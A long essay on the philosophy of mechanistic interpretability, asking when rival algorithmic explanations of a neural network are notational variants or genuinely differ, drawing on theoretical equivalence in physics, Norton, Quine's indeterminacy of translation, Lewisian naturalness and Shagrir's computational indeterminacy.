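Whether a feature is parasitic is partly a matter of judgement. *Parasite Features* defines the two directions as causally independent but does not define independence exactly. It offers two sufficient signs: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along one does not affect how the other works. Critics of an earlier, related argument replied that a map involving directions that later layers ignore is not necessarily misleading. This objection has less force against the carry variable, because the evidence there includes deletion as well as geometry.

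### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion about implementation and are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map, however complicated, reveals it. On their view, causal explanations identify ways to control a system and show what would happen if things were different. Even a contrived map does this, because it specifies which activations to set to produce each effect in the algorithm. They suggest that the theorem's proof is in this sense a recipe for controlling networks.

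They deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour equally well. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and want to know how it will respond to new inputs and how it will change with further training. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or neither does. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided that the child can tell the arrows apart. Failure would show that the child's internal state for the second pair represented, at best, sameness within a limited range of things.

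Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Their original test used new sentences but not new names. When they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still achieved perfect alignment and linear maps did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names, whereas something in the trained model carried over to new ones.

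However, new inputs do not always reveal a false match. The AND-first and OR-first experiments used freshly generated random numbers, so the non-linear maps were tested on inputs that were not in their training data. The algorithm that the researchers had not built in still got near-perfect scores. A useful test must differ from the training examples in a way that matters to the rival explanations, as the new names did. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

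Difficulty of learning is a weaker reason to dismiss contrived maps. Geiger and colleagues say that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. In the equality task, these networks did fail to learn a map for the algorithm that copies the first input, but they learned near-perfect maps for the other algorithms.

Further training could be another test. Suppose researchers retrain the pair-matching network so that its first pair counts as a match when the two items have opposite values. If the network checks the pairs separately, changing the first check should be enough, and the network should still handle the second pair as before. If it runs an algorithm with other variables, more of the network might have to change. Researchers could make these predictions before retraining, although they would also need assumptions about how training alters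 a network. Neither paper on the theorem reports such an experiment.

Geiger and colleagues hold that whether an explanation is good depends on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. On this view, Searle is partly right, since observers choose which behaviour to explain and which inputs to care about. But once they have fixed an algorithm, a map and a set of new inputs, they cannot affect whether the predictions are correct.

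### Missing constraints, missing evidence or no fact

The theorem implies that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs only if two further premises are added. The first is that the rival algorithms also give the same results under interventions that no input can produce, which the theorem does not show. The second is that a lookup table reveals as much as any other map about what a network computes.

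The networks with built-in algorithms count against the second premise. Training gave the AND-first network neurons that respond to swaps as the AND-first variables should, but did not do the same for the OR-first variables. A test that scores the two explanations of that network equally misses this difference. Someone who shares Searle's view could reply that treating neurons as the relevant parts is itself a choice. Whether that choice reflects anything in the network depends on broader views about when there is still a fact of the matter, and the theorem does not support one view over another.

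The result is best read as showing that the usual definition lacks a constraint on maps. Linearity is a useful candidate for that constraint, but it can admit parasite features and exclude variables that the network uses. A researcher who requires linearity assumes something about how the network stores information and should state that assumption, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other restrictions on explanations.

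Part of the problem is missing evidence. The map of the untrained model and the carry variable both passed the usual swap tests, but testing with new names then showed that the map was faulty, and deletion tests cast doubt on the carry variable. Such tests can undermine a particular map without settling which maps researchers should allow in general. Nobody has yet shown whether a complete set of interventions would distinguish between the rival explanations for the lookup tables in the proof.

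## When do two explanations differ only in notation?

Rivals A and C for the XOR network agree on every setting of its units, and renaming one variable turns A into C. Lookup-table maps can also match two algorithms to one network, but then no simple rule turns the variables of one algorithm into those of the other. To decide which rivals are notational variants, researchers need a standard for when two descriptions have the same content. Philosophers of physics have developed several such standards, because physicists often have two theories that make the same predictions.

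### From the same predictions to the same theory

*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) begins with Newton's *Principia*, which was published in Latin. Nobody thinks that its English and French translations contain new theories. Equivalent theories must at least make the same predictions about observations. Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity do not, since they predict slightly different orbits for Mercury. Some twentieth-century philosophers thought that making the same predictions was also sufficient, because they believed that a theory has no content beyond its testable predictions. Others disagree. Bohmian mechanics is a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions, unlike in the standard version. The two arguably make the same predictions, but philosophers rarely treat them as one theory.

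In the 1970s, Clark Glymour and W. V. O. Quine proposed that equivalent theories must also be translatable into each other. Glymour's criterion, definitional equivalence, requires that each theory can define the other's terms and that the two theories have the same consequences once these definitions are added. For example, a theory of families that uses only "parent" is equivalent to one that uses only "child", because x is a parent of y exactly when y is a child of x. Quine's version requires that reinterpreting the predicates of one theory can turn it into the other. Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, argues that this version mishandles important cases.

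Glymour applied his criterion to two forms of Newtonian gravity. In the usual form, a gravitational field pulls bodies off straight paths. In the other, there is no gravitational field, and bodies follow the straightest possible paths through a curved spacetime. Each description with a field translates into exactly one with curvature, but several descriptions with a field translate into the same curved one. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent, because the translation back is not unique.

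Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, replies that this criterion misses an important kind of equivalence. Physicists often treat several mathematical descriptions as the same physical situation. For instance, raising the voltage at every point of a circuit by 5 volts changes no current. If the field descriptions that match one curved description also count as the same situation, the translation works in both directions and the theories are equivalent by a standard called categorical equivalence.

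Two theories can translate perfectly into each other and still be about different things. The mathematics that describes a pollen grain drifting in water also describes stock prices, so replacing "position" with "price" turns one theory into the other. Lawrence Sklar objected on such grounds that formal criteria are not enough to establish equivalence, because equivalent theories must also make the same claims about the world. The same problem can arise with neural networks. If one explanation of an image classifier calls an internal variable "dog" and another calls it "fur", the two can have the same structure but make different predictions for an image of a hairless dog.

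### Velocity or momentum

Whether two formulations differ only in notation can depend heavily on the details, as a dispute over classical mechanics shows. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by its positions and velocities, and Hamiltonian mechanics describes it by its positions and momenta. For a single particle of mass m, momentum is p = mv, so the velocity determines the momentum and vice versa. Textbooks usually call the formulations equivalent, but the philosophers Jill North and Erik Curiel have argued that they are not.

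Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, proves that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent on some understandings of the theories and inequivalent on others. He considers only systems in which velocities and momenta determine each other. If both theories distinguish positions from the other quantities, and if the exact values of their energy functions matter, the standard translation between them is an equivalence. Physicists also use a more general form of Hamiltonian mechanics that does not single out positions. The standard translation between that form and Lagrangian mechanics is not an equivalence, which fits North's view that the Hamiltonian theory has less structure.

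The translation also fails if only the motions matter. The Lagrangian of a free particle is L = mv²/2. Doubling it leaves every motion the same, so on this understanding L and 2L are the same description. But the translation defines momentum from the Lagrangian, so doubling L doubles the momentum that goes with each velocity:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \;\to\; H = \frac{p^2}{2m}, \qquad 2L = mv^2 \;\to\; H = \frac{p^2}{4m}$$

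A particle with momentum p moves at speed p/m according to the first Hamiltonian and p/(2m) according to the second. One Lagrangian description therefore corresponds to two Hamiltonian ones.

Barrett concludes that the question has no clear answer until someone specifies what "equivalent" means and what each theory includes. For networks, researchers therefore need to specify whether an explanation covers only the algorithm's steps or also where the network carries them out.

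### Norton's argument

Philosophers often cite pairs of theories with the same predictions as evidence that observations can never settle which theory is true. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that such examples defeat their own purpose. If a proof that two theories agree on all observations is short enough for a journal article, the theories may well be variants of one theory. His argument runs as follows:

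1. A proof that two theories have the same observable consequences needs a manageable description of those consequences.
2. The description will probably rely on each theory's central concepts. If it could do without them, they would be superfluous.
3. A short proof is therefore likely to exist only if the two theories have similar structures.
4. If the structures convert into each other without loss, the theories are strong candidates for being variants.
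5. If one theory has extra structure, its predictions do not depend on that structure, which probably represents nothing physical.

Lorentz's theory of electromagnetism illustrates the last step. It makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity but adds an ether with a true state of rest, which no observation can identify. Most physicists decided the state of rest was superfluous. Norton stresses that nothing forced them to conclude this, and Lorentz continued to believe in it.

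Norton treats artificial rivals differently. Suppose someone claims that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with the fossils that an ancient Earth would have left. Working out what those fossils should look like requires ordinary geology, which the claim contradicts. Norton regards the claim as a badly supported rival rather than a notational variant. He argues that observable consequences shared by two theories need not support both equally.

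Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, discuss an argument, adapted from Norton's, that we should always presume such rivals are one theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that treating rivals as notational variants requires strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning.

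Norton's argument is less convincing for small networks, because researchers can describe everything a small network does without using the concepts of any explanation. A four-row table proves that two XOR algorithms always give the same output, however different their steps are. The intermediate variables are not superfluous either, since researchers can intervene on the states that are supposed to carry them. A fairer comparison would count the results of all interventions as observations, but a computer can sometimes check all of these too.

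The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps is a harder case for Norton. Its proof is short and general, yet it matches a network to algorithms that have little in common. But the proof does not establish that they agree on every intervention. The case also resembles the story about 4004 BC, because researchers can fill in the map's lookup table only if they already know which activations make the later layers give each answer. They are then crediting the algorithm with computation that the network does. By Norton's standards, an explanation that depends on such a map looks more like a poorly supported rival than a variant.

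### A change of notation that passes

Two explanations of a network should count as notational variants only if each can be translated into the other without loss, and the translation preserves the predicted result of every intervention and what each variable is about. Because a mechanistic explanation includes an alignment map, the translation should also preserve which part of the network carries each variable.

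Renaming a variable passes these tests, and so does listing the hidden neurons in a different order, provided the map changes to match. A less obvious example comes from the toy network that computes whether its two pairs of inputs are alike. Its first two neurons compute u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the first pair matches when u = v. Someone could instead describe these neurons by their sum, u + v, and their difference, u − v, and the first pair would then match when the difference is 0.

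If the first two inputs are 1 and 0, then u = 1 and v = 0, so the sum and the difference are both 1. Suppose a researcher sets u and v to 0, which in the new notation means setting the sum and the difference to 0. On either description, the first pair now counts as a match and the network's answer changes accordingly. The translation loses nothing, because we can recover u by adding the sum and the difference and halving the result, then recover v by subtracting u from the sum. The translation doesn't involve the neurons for the second pair.

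The two descriptions match for the pair of neurons as a whole, but they differ in what counts as changing one quantity at a time. Raising the sum by 1 while keeping the difference fixed means raising both neurons by 0.5. So a claim about the first neuron alone does not translate into a claim about the sum alone.

### A lossless translation that fails

The same toy network also provides a case where two explanations differ in more than notation. Let P mean "the first pair matches", Q mean "the second pair matches" and S mean "the pairs are alike", so that S is 1 when P and Q are equal. One explanation uses P and Q, and the other uses P and S. Each can be translated into the other without losing information, because Q is 1 exactly when P and S are equal. But "change P and leave the other variable alone" describes a different intervention in each explanation.

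| P | Q | S | Network's answer | Answer if P flips and Q stays fixed | Answer if P flips and S stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the explanation with P and Q, P is a cause of the answer because flipping it always changes the answer. In the explanation with P and S, the answer depends only on S, so flipping P makes no difference. Both explanations are correct about the interventions they describe. Flipping P with Q fixed means changing only the first pair's neurons, while flipping P with S fixed means also changing the second pair's.

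*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses an almost identical example to explain the problem. Any reversible translation preserves the match between a network and an algorithm, as long as researchers translate the interventions too. But the match specifies where the network represents each variable only if each variable has its own separate block of neurons and setting a variable means setting its block to a fixed value. Causal abstractions that meet these conditions are called constructive.

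The explanation with P and S does not have this property. P depends on the first pair's neurons, but S depends on both pairs' neurons, so the two variables cannot have separate blocks. Interventions also change when translated. "Set Q to 1" becomes "set S to P's current value", which copies P into S instead of setting S to a fixed value.

Zaghw and colleagues prove exactly which translations are safe in general. A translation T preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if

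$$T = \sigma \circ D$$

Here D is any reversible change within the separate blocks, and σ reorders the coordinates, moving each variable's label along with them. Replacing u and v with their sum and difference is a change of type D. A translation without this form breaks at least one abstraction but may leave others intact. For example, suppose one block contains two bits and the only variable read from it is whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever a bit in another block is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change the variable.

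Some methods for finding features inside a network can identify a block without identifying the individual coordinates within it. The theorem implies that researchers can still interpret interventions on the whole block. To illustrate this, Zaghw and colleagues trained 11 autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Five reconstructed the data accurately. When they edited a block in one of these five and transferred the edit to the other four, the normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The data were synthetic and suited the autoencoders' design, and the researchers knew the true variables, so the experiment does not show how to find such blocks in a language model.

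Retraining the network to treat opposites as a match in the first pair might also separate the two explanations. If training alters as few variables as possible, only P should change under the explanation with P and Q, but both variables should change under the explanation with P and S.

The greater simplicity of one explanation is weaker evidence that the two differ in content. Lagrange's equations are often easier to solve than Newton's, but this does not settle whether they express a new theory. A very complicated map is suspicious mainly because it may do some of the computing. In the explanation with P and S, for example, the map compares the two pairs, but the network does this in its later layers.

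### Equivalent if they explain the same networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a different standard. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation fits it under some permitted alignment map. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, so any network that fits one must also fit the other. To allow for degrees, they define the distance between explanations A₁ and A₂ as

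$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\, \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)$$

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are the sets of permitted maps, and Π₁⁻¹(A₁) is the set of implementations of A₁. The Hausdorff distance, d_H, between two sets is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

This definition separates non-identifiability from a difference in notation. If two explanations fit the same network, the sets of networks that implement them overlap, but the explanations are equivalent only if those sets are identical. Researchers can therefore show that two explanations of the same network are not equivalent by building another network that only one of them fits.

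Whether two explanations differ only in notation depends on which maps are allowed. If each variable must have its own neurons, the toy network implements the explanation with P and Q but not the one with P and S. If any reversible map is allowed, it implements both. Under the assumptions of the theorem about unrestricted maps, all algorithms for a task would have the same implementations, so they would count as equivalent. At the other extreme, if an explanation is a complete copy of the network and only one map is allowed, even a small change to the weights produces a different explanation.

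Sun and Toneva also provide an algorithm, Congruity, that estimates whether two networks share an explanation without finding out what it is. It alters components that do not affect the behaviour, which produces a variant that should have the same explanation. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each side. If s is the number of times the variant is at least as close, the score is

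$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an explanation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The researchers first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, then made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

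They then tested language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers could not say why.

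The scores are hard to interpret on their own. When the researchers compared GPT-2's general next-word prediction with its method for labelling parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting algorithms. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations guarantee similar explanations only when the implementations of each explanation are close together. Congruity compares networks, so researchers cannot use it to choose between two explanations of a single network.

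### Clock and pizza

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues presented the pizza method as a different algorithm from the clock method that earlier researchers had found. The clock method multiplies numbers that represent the two inputs, while the pizza method only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. In one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

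The two methods also differ in how the scores respond to small changes in each input's representation. The pizza method treats the inputs symmetrically, and the clock method generally does not. The measured similarity between the responses to the two inputs was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in a clock network.

No change of notation could remove these differences, because renaming a network's internal variables does not change the scores it produces. For example, if the numbers from 0 to 58 lie in order around one circle, the extra factor in a pizza network's score is about 0.03 for inputs 29 apart and 1 for equal inputs. The clock method predicts the same score in both cases.

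McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods nevertheless share an abstract algorithm, and part of their evidence comes from a harmless change of notation. In these networks, a neuron's response rises and falls as an input runs from 0 to 58. A neuron that goes through 17 cycles looks very different from one that goes through only one. But if the inputs are listed in steps of 7 (0, 7, 14 and so on, wrapping around at 59), the first neuron also goes through one cycle, because 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. After this reordering, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention look much the same.

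In all three types, each neuron is active for a group of inputs that are close together in the new order. The number of different frequencies the networks learn grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in this example). McCracken and colleagues prove that this many are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, if the frequencies are random and the neurons follow simple waves.

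Two methods can fit the same abstract algorithm without being notational variants, just as algorithms with different steps can both compute XOR. *On the geometry and topology of representations* compares hundreds of circuits and argues for the stronger claim that the two architectures learn representations with equivalent geometry and topology, and do not produce distinct circuits. If so, the original account made an empirical mistake about how the networks differ, not a confusion over notation.

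## If no intervention separates two explanations, is there a fact about which is right?

Rivals A and C for the XOR network agree on every intervention, but they describe the same thing in different notation, so nobody has to choose between them. The choice is harder if no intervention separates two explanations and neither translates into the other. Quine argued that translation between human languages involves choices of this kind, and that no fact makes one option right. Philosophers still dispute his argument, but it describes conditions under which a question would have no answer even given all the evidence.

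### Translating a foreign physicist

Quine (1970) argues in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* that past observations do not settle which physical theory is true, because a future observation may conflict with any theory. Past and future observations together may not settle it either, since an event that would refute a theory can happen where nobody is looking. Quine thinks that two theories could contradict each other and still both fit a complete list of observable events at every place and time, including those nobody observed.

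Suppose a linguist meets a physicist whose language nobody has translated. The linguist can match simple reports, such as "it is raining", by noting when the physicist agrees to them. For theoretical sentences, the main check on a translation is that the simple reports implied by the theory still match. The physicist may therefore believe A according to one translation manual and B according to another. New data can't settle which manual is right, because A and B both fit any data. Asking the physicist can't settle it either, because each manual translates the answer differently. If one manual is much simpler, the linguist can choose it. If both are about equally cumbersome, the linguist will probably keep whichever came first.

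Even if the linguist accepts A as the true theory of physics, that does not settle what the foreigner believes. Quine therefore says the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. He also denies that brain science would settle what the foreigner believes, because he sees no reason to expect a separate physical mechanism for every distinction people can draw when they talk about minds. He doubts that it means anything to ask whether the foreigner "really" believes A or B.

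### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky saw only ordinary underdetermination here. Physicists adopt tentative theories that go beyond their data, and he thought linguists could do the same. McGinn makes a similar point in *Determinacy of Translation*. It is logically possible that space keeps switching between Newton's geometry and Einstein's and has Einstein's whenever anyone tests it, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about which geometry space has. McGinn thinks indeterminacy about the mind is even less credible, because people have first-person access to their own thoughts.

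Quine (1968), in *Replies*, accepts part of the comparison, agreeing that physical theories and translation manuals both go beyond all possible data. If we assume that current physics is true and add every other truth about nature, including those nobody will ever observe, we settle the choice between rival physical theories. But Quine claims that the indeterminacy of translation withstands even "the whole truth about nature", which leaves the choice between rival manuals unsettled. He treats physics differently because he recognises no higher standard for overruling physicists about what the facts are.

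*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* considers two accounts that contradict each other but fit the same possible evidence, where one of them is true. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes that one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. For Quine, the relevant facts are physical, so the choice is indeterminate if the accounts are physically equivalent, meaning that they are compatible with exactly the same arrangements of fundamental physical states. Rival theories of physics can fit the same observations without being physically equivalent, but Quine thinks that rival translation manuals can be physically equivalent and still differ.

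The same paper asks what justifies Quine in saying that some choices are not the business of physicists. It argues that any answer brings back a distinction he rejected, between sentences true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is. Quine would then have to give up one of his two best-known doctrines.

Quine's confidence in the argument also declined. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, quotes him as saying in 1979 that he no longer liked the 1970 version for cases where one of the two theories is our own. A good translator prefers foreigners to agree with us where possible, which favours the manual that credits them with our physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* adds another difficulty. A translation should preserve the links between sentences, such as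 people's tendency to accept one sentence if they accept another, and two manuals might not be able to preserve all these links and still disagree. In some late works, Quine called the claim that whole sentences have rival correct translations a "conjecture".

He remained sure of a weaker claim about single words. A manual can translate a foreign word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part" and keep the content of the whole sentence the same, provided it changes its translation of the surrounding words to compensate. The tie between A and C is like this, because C's change of variable and its change of output rule cancel out. The stronger claim would correspond to two algorithms with different steps that agree on every intervention and have no translation between them. Lookup-table maps might provide examples, but nobody has shown that they do.

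### How closely a network fits

Readers of Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate can always suspect that some undiscovered fact about the speaker's brain would settle which translation is right. But researchers can inspect every part of a neural network, so if no intervention separates two explanations of it, unobserved parts can't be the reason.

The evidence is also easier to define for a network than for a speaker. Quine's evidence consists mainly of a speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences. George (2014) argues in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine cannot explain what agreement is in terms of publicly observable behaviour. Quine once suggested identifying it with activity in certain muscle fibres, but people do not observe this activity in each other when they talk. A network's outputs are numbers, which researchers can record without first deciding what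 counts as agreement.

The comparison with translation fails in other respects. A translation manual only has to fit what speakers say and do, so its grammar and vocabulary need not correspond to anything in their heads, but a mechanistic explanation includes an alignment map, so it must also fit particular internal states. This is why one swap could refute the claim that an output gate was XNOR, even though XNOR and AND gave the same outputs in ordinary runs.

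The facts about a network's weights and activations also leave out how people trained it, what its inputs measure and what people use its outputs for. These wider facts may determine which of two explanations is right even when all the weights and activations do not.

"Physically equivalent" is also a stricter standard than "fits every fact about this network", because the definition covers every possible arrangement of physical states, not only the actual one. Two explanations that fit every fact about one network but differ on another, as in Sun and Toneva's test, are therefore not physically equivalent.

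The comparison is weakest when it comes to Quine's reasons. According to Raatikainen, his argument depends on how people learn languages, not on physicalism, which Quine himself called irrelevant to it. Children have no access to other people's minds and can learn what words mean only from what others say and do in public, so Quine concludes that meaning cannot go beyond what public behaviour could reveal. But a network can run an algorithm whether or not anyone could learn that algorithm by watching the network.

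### One privileged algorithm

Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm even if several candidates pass every test. Rival explanations of one network are about the same low-level facts, so realists have to say which of those facts makes one explanation right.

Putnam raised a more general problem when he argued that almost any consistent theory can be made true if we are free to choose what its words refer to. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real similarities between things. "Green" is more natural than "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. On Lewis's view, other things being equal, an interpretation that matches words to natural properties is better than one that matches them to contrived properties, even if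 both fit everything speakers say.

The same idea would count against lookup-table maps. A variable that follows the activation of one neuron, or a simple sum of several, seems more natural than one that needs a separate entry for every input. A realist can therefore say facts about the network make the simpler map right, even if both maps pass every possible intervention test. This would also explain why researchers distrust the lookup table before they find a test it fails.

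It is less clear what makes a variable natural in a network. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in physical terms. But the same network can run on chips that store its activations in different ways, so even one neuron's activation would take a very long time to define physically. Realists could instead measure naturalness by the network's architecture, for example by whether a weighted sum in the next layer can recover the variable. They would then need to defend using the architecture rather than physics, and Chalmers saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states. Even if they succeeded, naturalness would not settle whether A or C is right. "Active" and "inactive" are equally natural descriptions of a neuron, so h2 is no more natural than its negation.

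#### Simplicity and other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed in 2025 that researchers judge mechanistic explanations by virtues such as simplicity and the ability to unify different findings. Scientists often choose between theories this way, so interpretability researchers would not be doing anything unusual.

Simplicity can also be measured by how short a proof an explanation makes possible. Wu and colleagues, for example, used their account of permutation networks to guarantee accuracy without checking every input. An explanation that leaves out the important structure can't provide this shortcut. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard such proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations. But a short proof also depends on the explanation being correct, so its success does not show that simplicity alone is a guide to the truth.

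Simplicity does not break every tie either. Written out in full, A and C each contain one "not". A has it in the definition of h2, which is NAND ("not both inputs"), while C defines g as "both inputs" and has the "not" in its output rule. This is why A's output rule, "h1 and h2", looks shorter than C's, "h1 and not g".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a more general limit, using the network that copies its input into two units. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that ignores the units' names must score "the first unit is the circuit" and "the second unit is the circuit" equally. Interventions broke that tie, but if a tie that remained after all interventions had the same symmetry, such a preference could not break it either.

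The paper does not dispute realism but replies that identifiability matters to realists too, because a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Even if naturalness makes one of two tied explanations true, the realist still needs a reliable way to recognise naturalness. Otherwise, which algorithm the network runs may be a fact that nobody can discover.

### Several algorithms at once

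Pluralists hold that a network can implement several algorithms, and that each implementation is a fact about the network. Shagrir makes a similar point with an electronic gate that has three voltage levels. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. What it computes depends on which voltages count as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 | Low and medium count as 1 |
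|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR | OR |

If only high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If medium voltage also counts as 1, it computes OR. No measurement or intervention could refute either description, because each is correct for every combination of voltages. The descriptions differ in more than notation, since someone who knows only that a voltage is not high cannot tell whether it is low or medium. Neurons can be similarly ambiguous. In one of Méloux and colleagues' circuits, the same neuron computed NAND or NOR depending on where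 the researchers drew the line between 0 and 1.

A pluralist sees no puzzle in the gate implementing both AND and OR. On this view, one thing can implement many algorithms, just as Edinburgh is north of both London and Paris. Geiger and colleagues' permissive view of implementation is pluralist in this sense.

Pluralism is closer to Quine's position than it may seem. George explains that when Quine says there is no fact about which adequate translation manual is correct, he means that all of them are correct. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* likewise points out that Quine can accept that a foreign word denotes rabbits, though he denies that any fact favours this account over an equivalent alternative.

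But two accounts that contradict each other cannot both be true, so pluralists have to show that the contradiction is only apparent. Quine considered doing this for rival theories of physics by treating a word that appears in both as two different words with the same spelling, an idea he credited to the philosopher Donald Davidson. For the gate, "the output is 1" means "the voltage is high" in one description and "the voltage is not low" in the other, so the descriptions do not conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine went back and forth on whether to call both theories true in physics, but he thought little depended on the answer.

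Pluralism is less attractive if implementation is too easy. Under the assumptions of the theorem about unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. Saying that it runs one of them would then tell us only that it solves the task. Geiger and colleagues' test of prediction on new inputs gives researchers a reason to prefer some explanations, but it means that implementation alone is not enough for an explanation.

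### What the states represent

Shagrir argued instead, in 2001, that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Suppose the gate receives signals from two smoke detectors, which send a low voltage for clean air, medium for haze and high for dense smoke. If the signals are meant to report dense smoke, only high means yes, and the gate computes AND. If they are meant to report any smoke at all, medium also means yes, and the gate computes OR. In the same way, we say that a calculator adds because its states stand for numbers, although someone could relabel the states so that it computed something else.

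Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish two kinds of computational indeterminacy. The first is about how to group physical states into abstract ones, such as whether medium voltage belongs with high or with low. The second is about how to interpret the abstract states once they are grouped. For example, the first and last readings in the table group the voltages the same way but swap 0 and 1, which changes AND into OR.

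Later units in a network can sometimes help determine how to group the voltages. If later units respond only to high voltages, the difference between low and medium has no further effect, so the AND reading captures everything the network uses. If some later units respond to high voltages and others also respond to medium ones, the network uses both groupings. But later units don't help determine which group to label 0 and which to label 1, because one can swap the labels throughout the network's interior and adjust every rule to match.

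However, if what a network represents is itself indeterminate, representation may not settle what the network computes. Quine's argument for indeterminacy was originally about meaning. There is also a practical difficulty, because researchers often look for a network's algorithm to learn what its states represent. If they need to know what the states represent before they can identify the algorithm, they need another way to find out.

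The network's training and use could settle which explanation is right, as with the smoke detectors. But then two identical networks in different surroundings might compute different functions, and no intervention on either network would show it. On this view, one explanation can be right even when no intervention separates it from its rival, because the relevant facts lie outside the network.

### Useful explanations without a true one

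In 1980, Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism, the view that scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things, as long as it is right about everything observable. On his view, virtues such as simplicity are reasons to use a theory but not to think it true. This challenges realists who use simplicity to identify a network's real algorithm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws on van Fraassen and other philosophers to defend a pragmatic view of explanations as models for prediction, manipulation and control. On this view, no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. But once researchers fix the task, which explanation does best is an objective matter. If several do equally well, researchers should report the whole set instead of picking one.

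The question matters very little to someone who wants to control a network. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention, such as changing an activation, then knowing which one is right would not improve an engineer's decisions.

Success at prediction can mislead, though. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the activations of the language model BERT whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and could not statistically distinguish their performance from that of the probes on the real model at any layer. The original probes' success therefore did not show that training had given BERT a representation of sentiment.

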